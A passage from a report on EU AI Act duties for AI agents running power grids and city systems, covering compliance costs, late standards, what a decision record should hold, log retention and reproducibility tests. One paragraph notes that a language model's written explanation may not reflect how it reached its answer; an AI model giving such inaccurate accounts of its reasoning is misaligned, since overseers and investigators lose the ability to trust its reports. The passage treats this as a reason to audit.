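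Companies object that the duties are too heavy. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, and they got 16 months. The European Union acknowledges in the amending law that the burden has been heavier than expected, which it blames on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

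A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Without those, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as sufficient accuracy or robustness.

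Much of the work would be necessary even without the rules, because a network company that lets an agent redispatch power plants needs the test results, logs and stop function for its own safety case. But the cost falls unevenly. If an assessment costs €500,000, a vendor with 100 cities as customers spends €5,000 per city, while a city that builds its own signal agent pays the whole amount. The rules could therefore lead cities to buy from a few large vendors, and those cities would then share the same faults and security weaknesses. Publicly funded test scenarios and document templates would reduce the cost without lowering the requirements.

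### Whether a company can reconstruct a decision

All the binding rules depend on someone being able to find out afterwards what happened. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who told the trade publication Utility Dive in October that most utilities would be unable to establish what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but it fits Wilden's report that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

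The record of a decision has to contain more than the command. For a 20 MW redispatch at 17:55, it might include the following.

| Part of the record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| What the agent read | The measurements with their times, the forecast, and the version of the grid model |
| Which agent it was | Its identity, software version, trained model and settings |
| What it considered | Each remedy it simulated, with the predicted flows |
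| What it did | The exact command, and whether the monitor changed it |
| What people did | Who saw the proposal or notice, and how they responded |
| What followed | The measured flows over the next half hour |

Collecting the pieces of each record from separate systems and keeping those systems' clocks in step is harder than storing the records. After a fast cascade of failures, a record whose timestamp is off by two seconds can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, because an agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, and at 5 megabytes each, their records would fit on a single ordinary disk.

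How well the record explains a decision depends on the type of agent. A controller built from rules and simulations, like Krame Kadurha and colleagues' contest entry, is the easiest case, because a rerun shows which remedy scored best. An engineer with the same model and inputs can reproduce a neural network's answer, but the rerun does not show why the network preferred it. The engineer can change one input at a time to see which ones mattered. A language model may answer differently on each run, and its written explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The company should therefore save the original output and every tool call, and treat the explanation as a claim to check.

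The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for grids. ENTSO-E's final report on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 came out in 2026, more than eight months after the event. Investigators would normally ask for the relevant logs early, but they might later discover that they also need records from weeks before the blackout, for instance to see whether an agent had missed similar warnings. Keeping logs for a full year would also cover both the summer and the winter peak.

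A company can test its records before anyone needs them by having an engineer who did not build the agent pick 20 past decisions at random and try to reproduce each from the log alone. If all 20 attempts succeed, the company can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of its decisions are reproducible. The sample should include some decisions made during a storm or a computer fault, because investigators are most likely to ask about those and their logs are most likely to have gaps.
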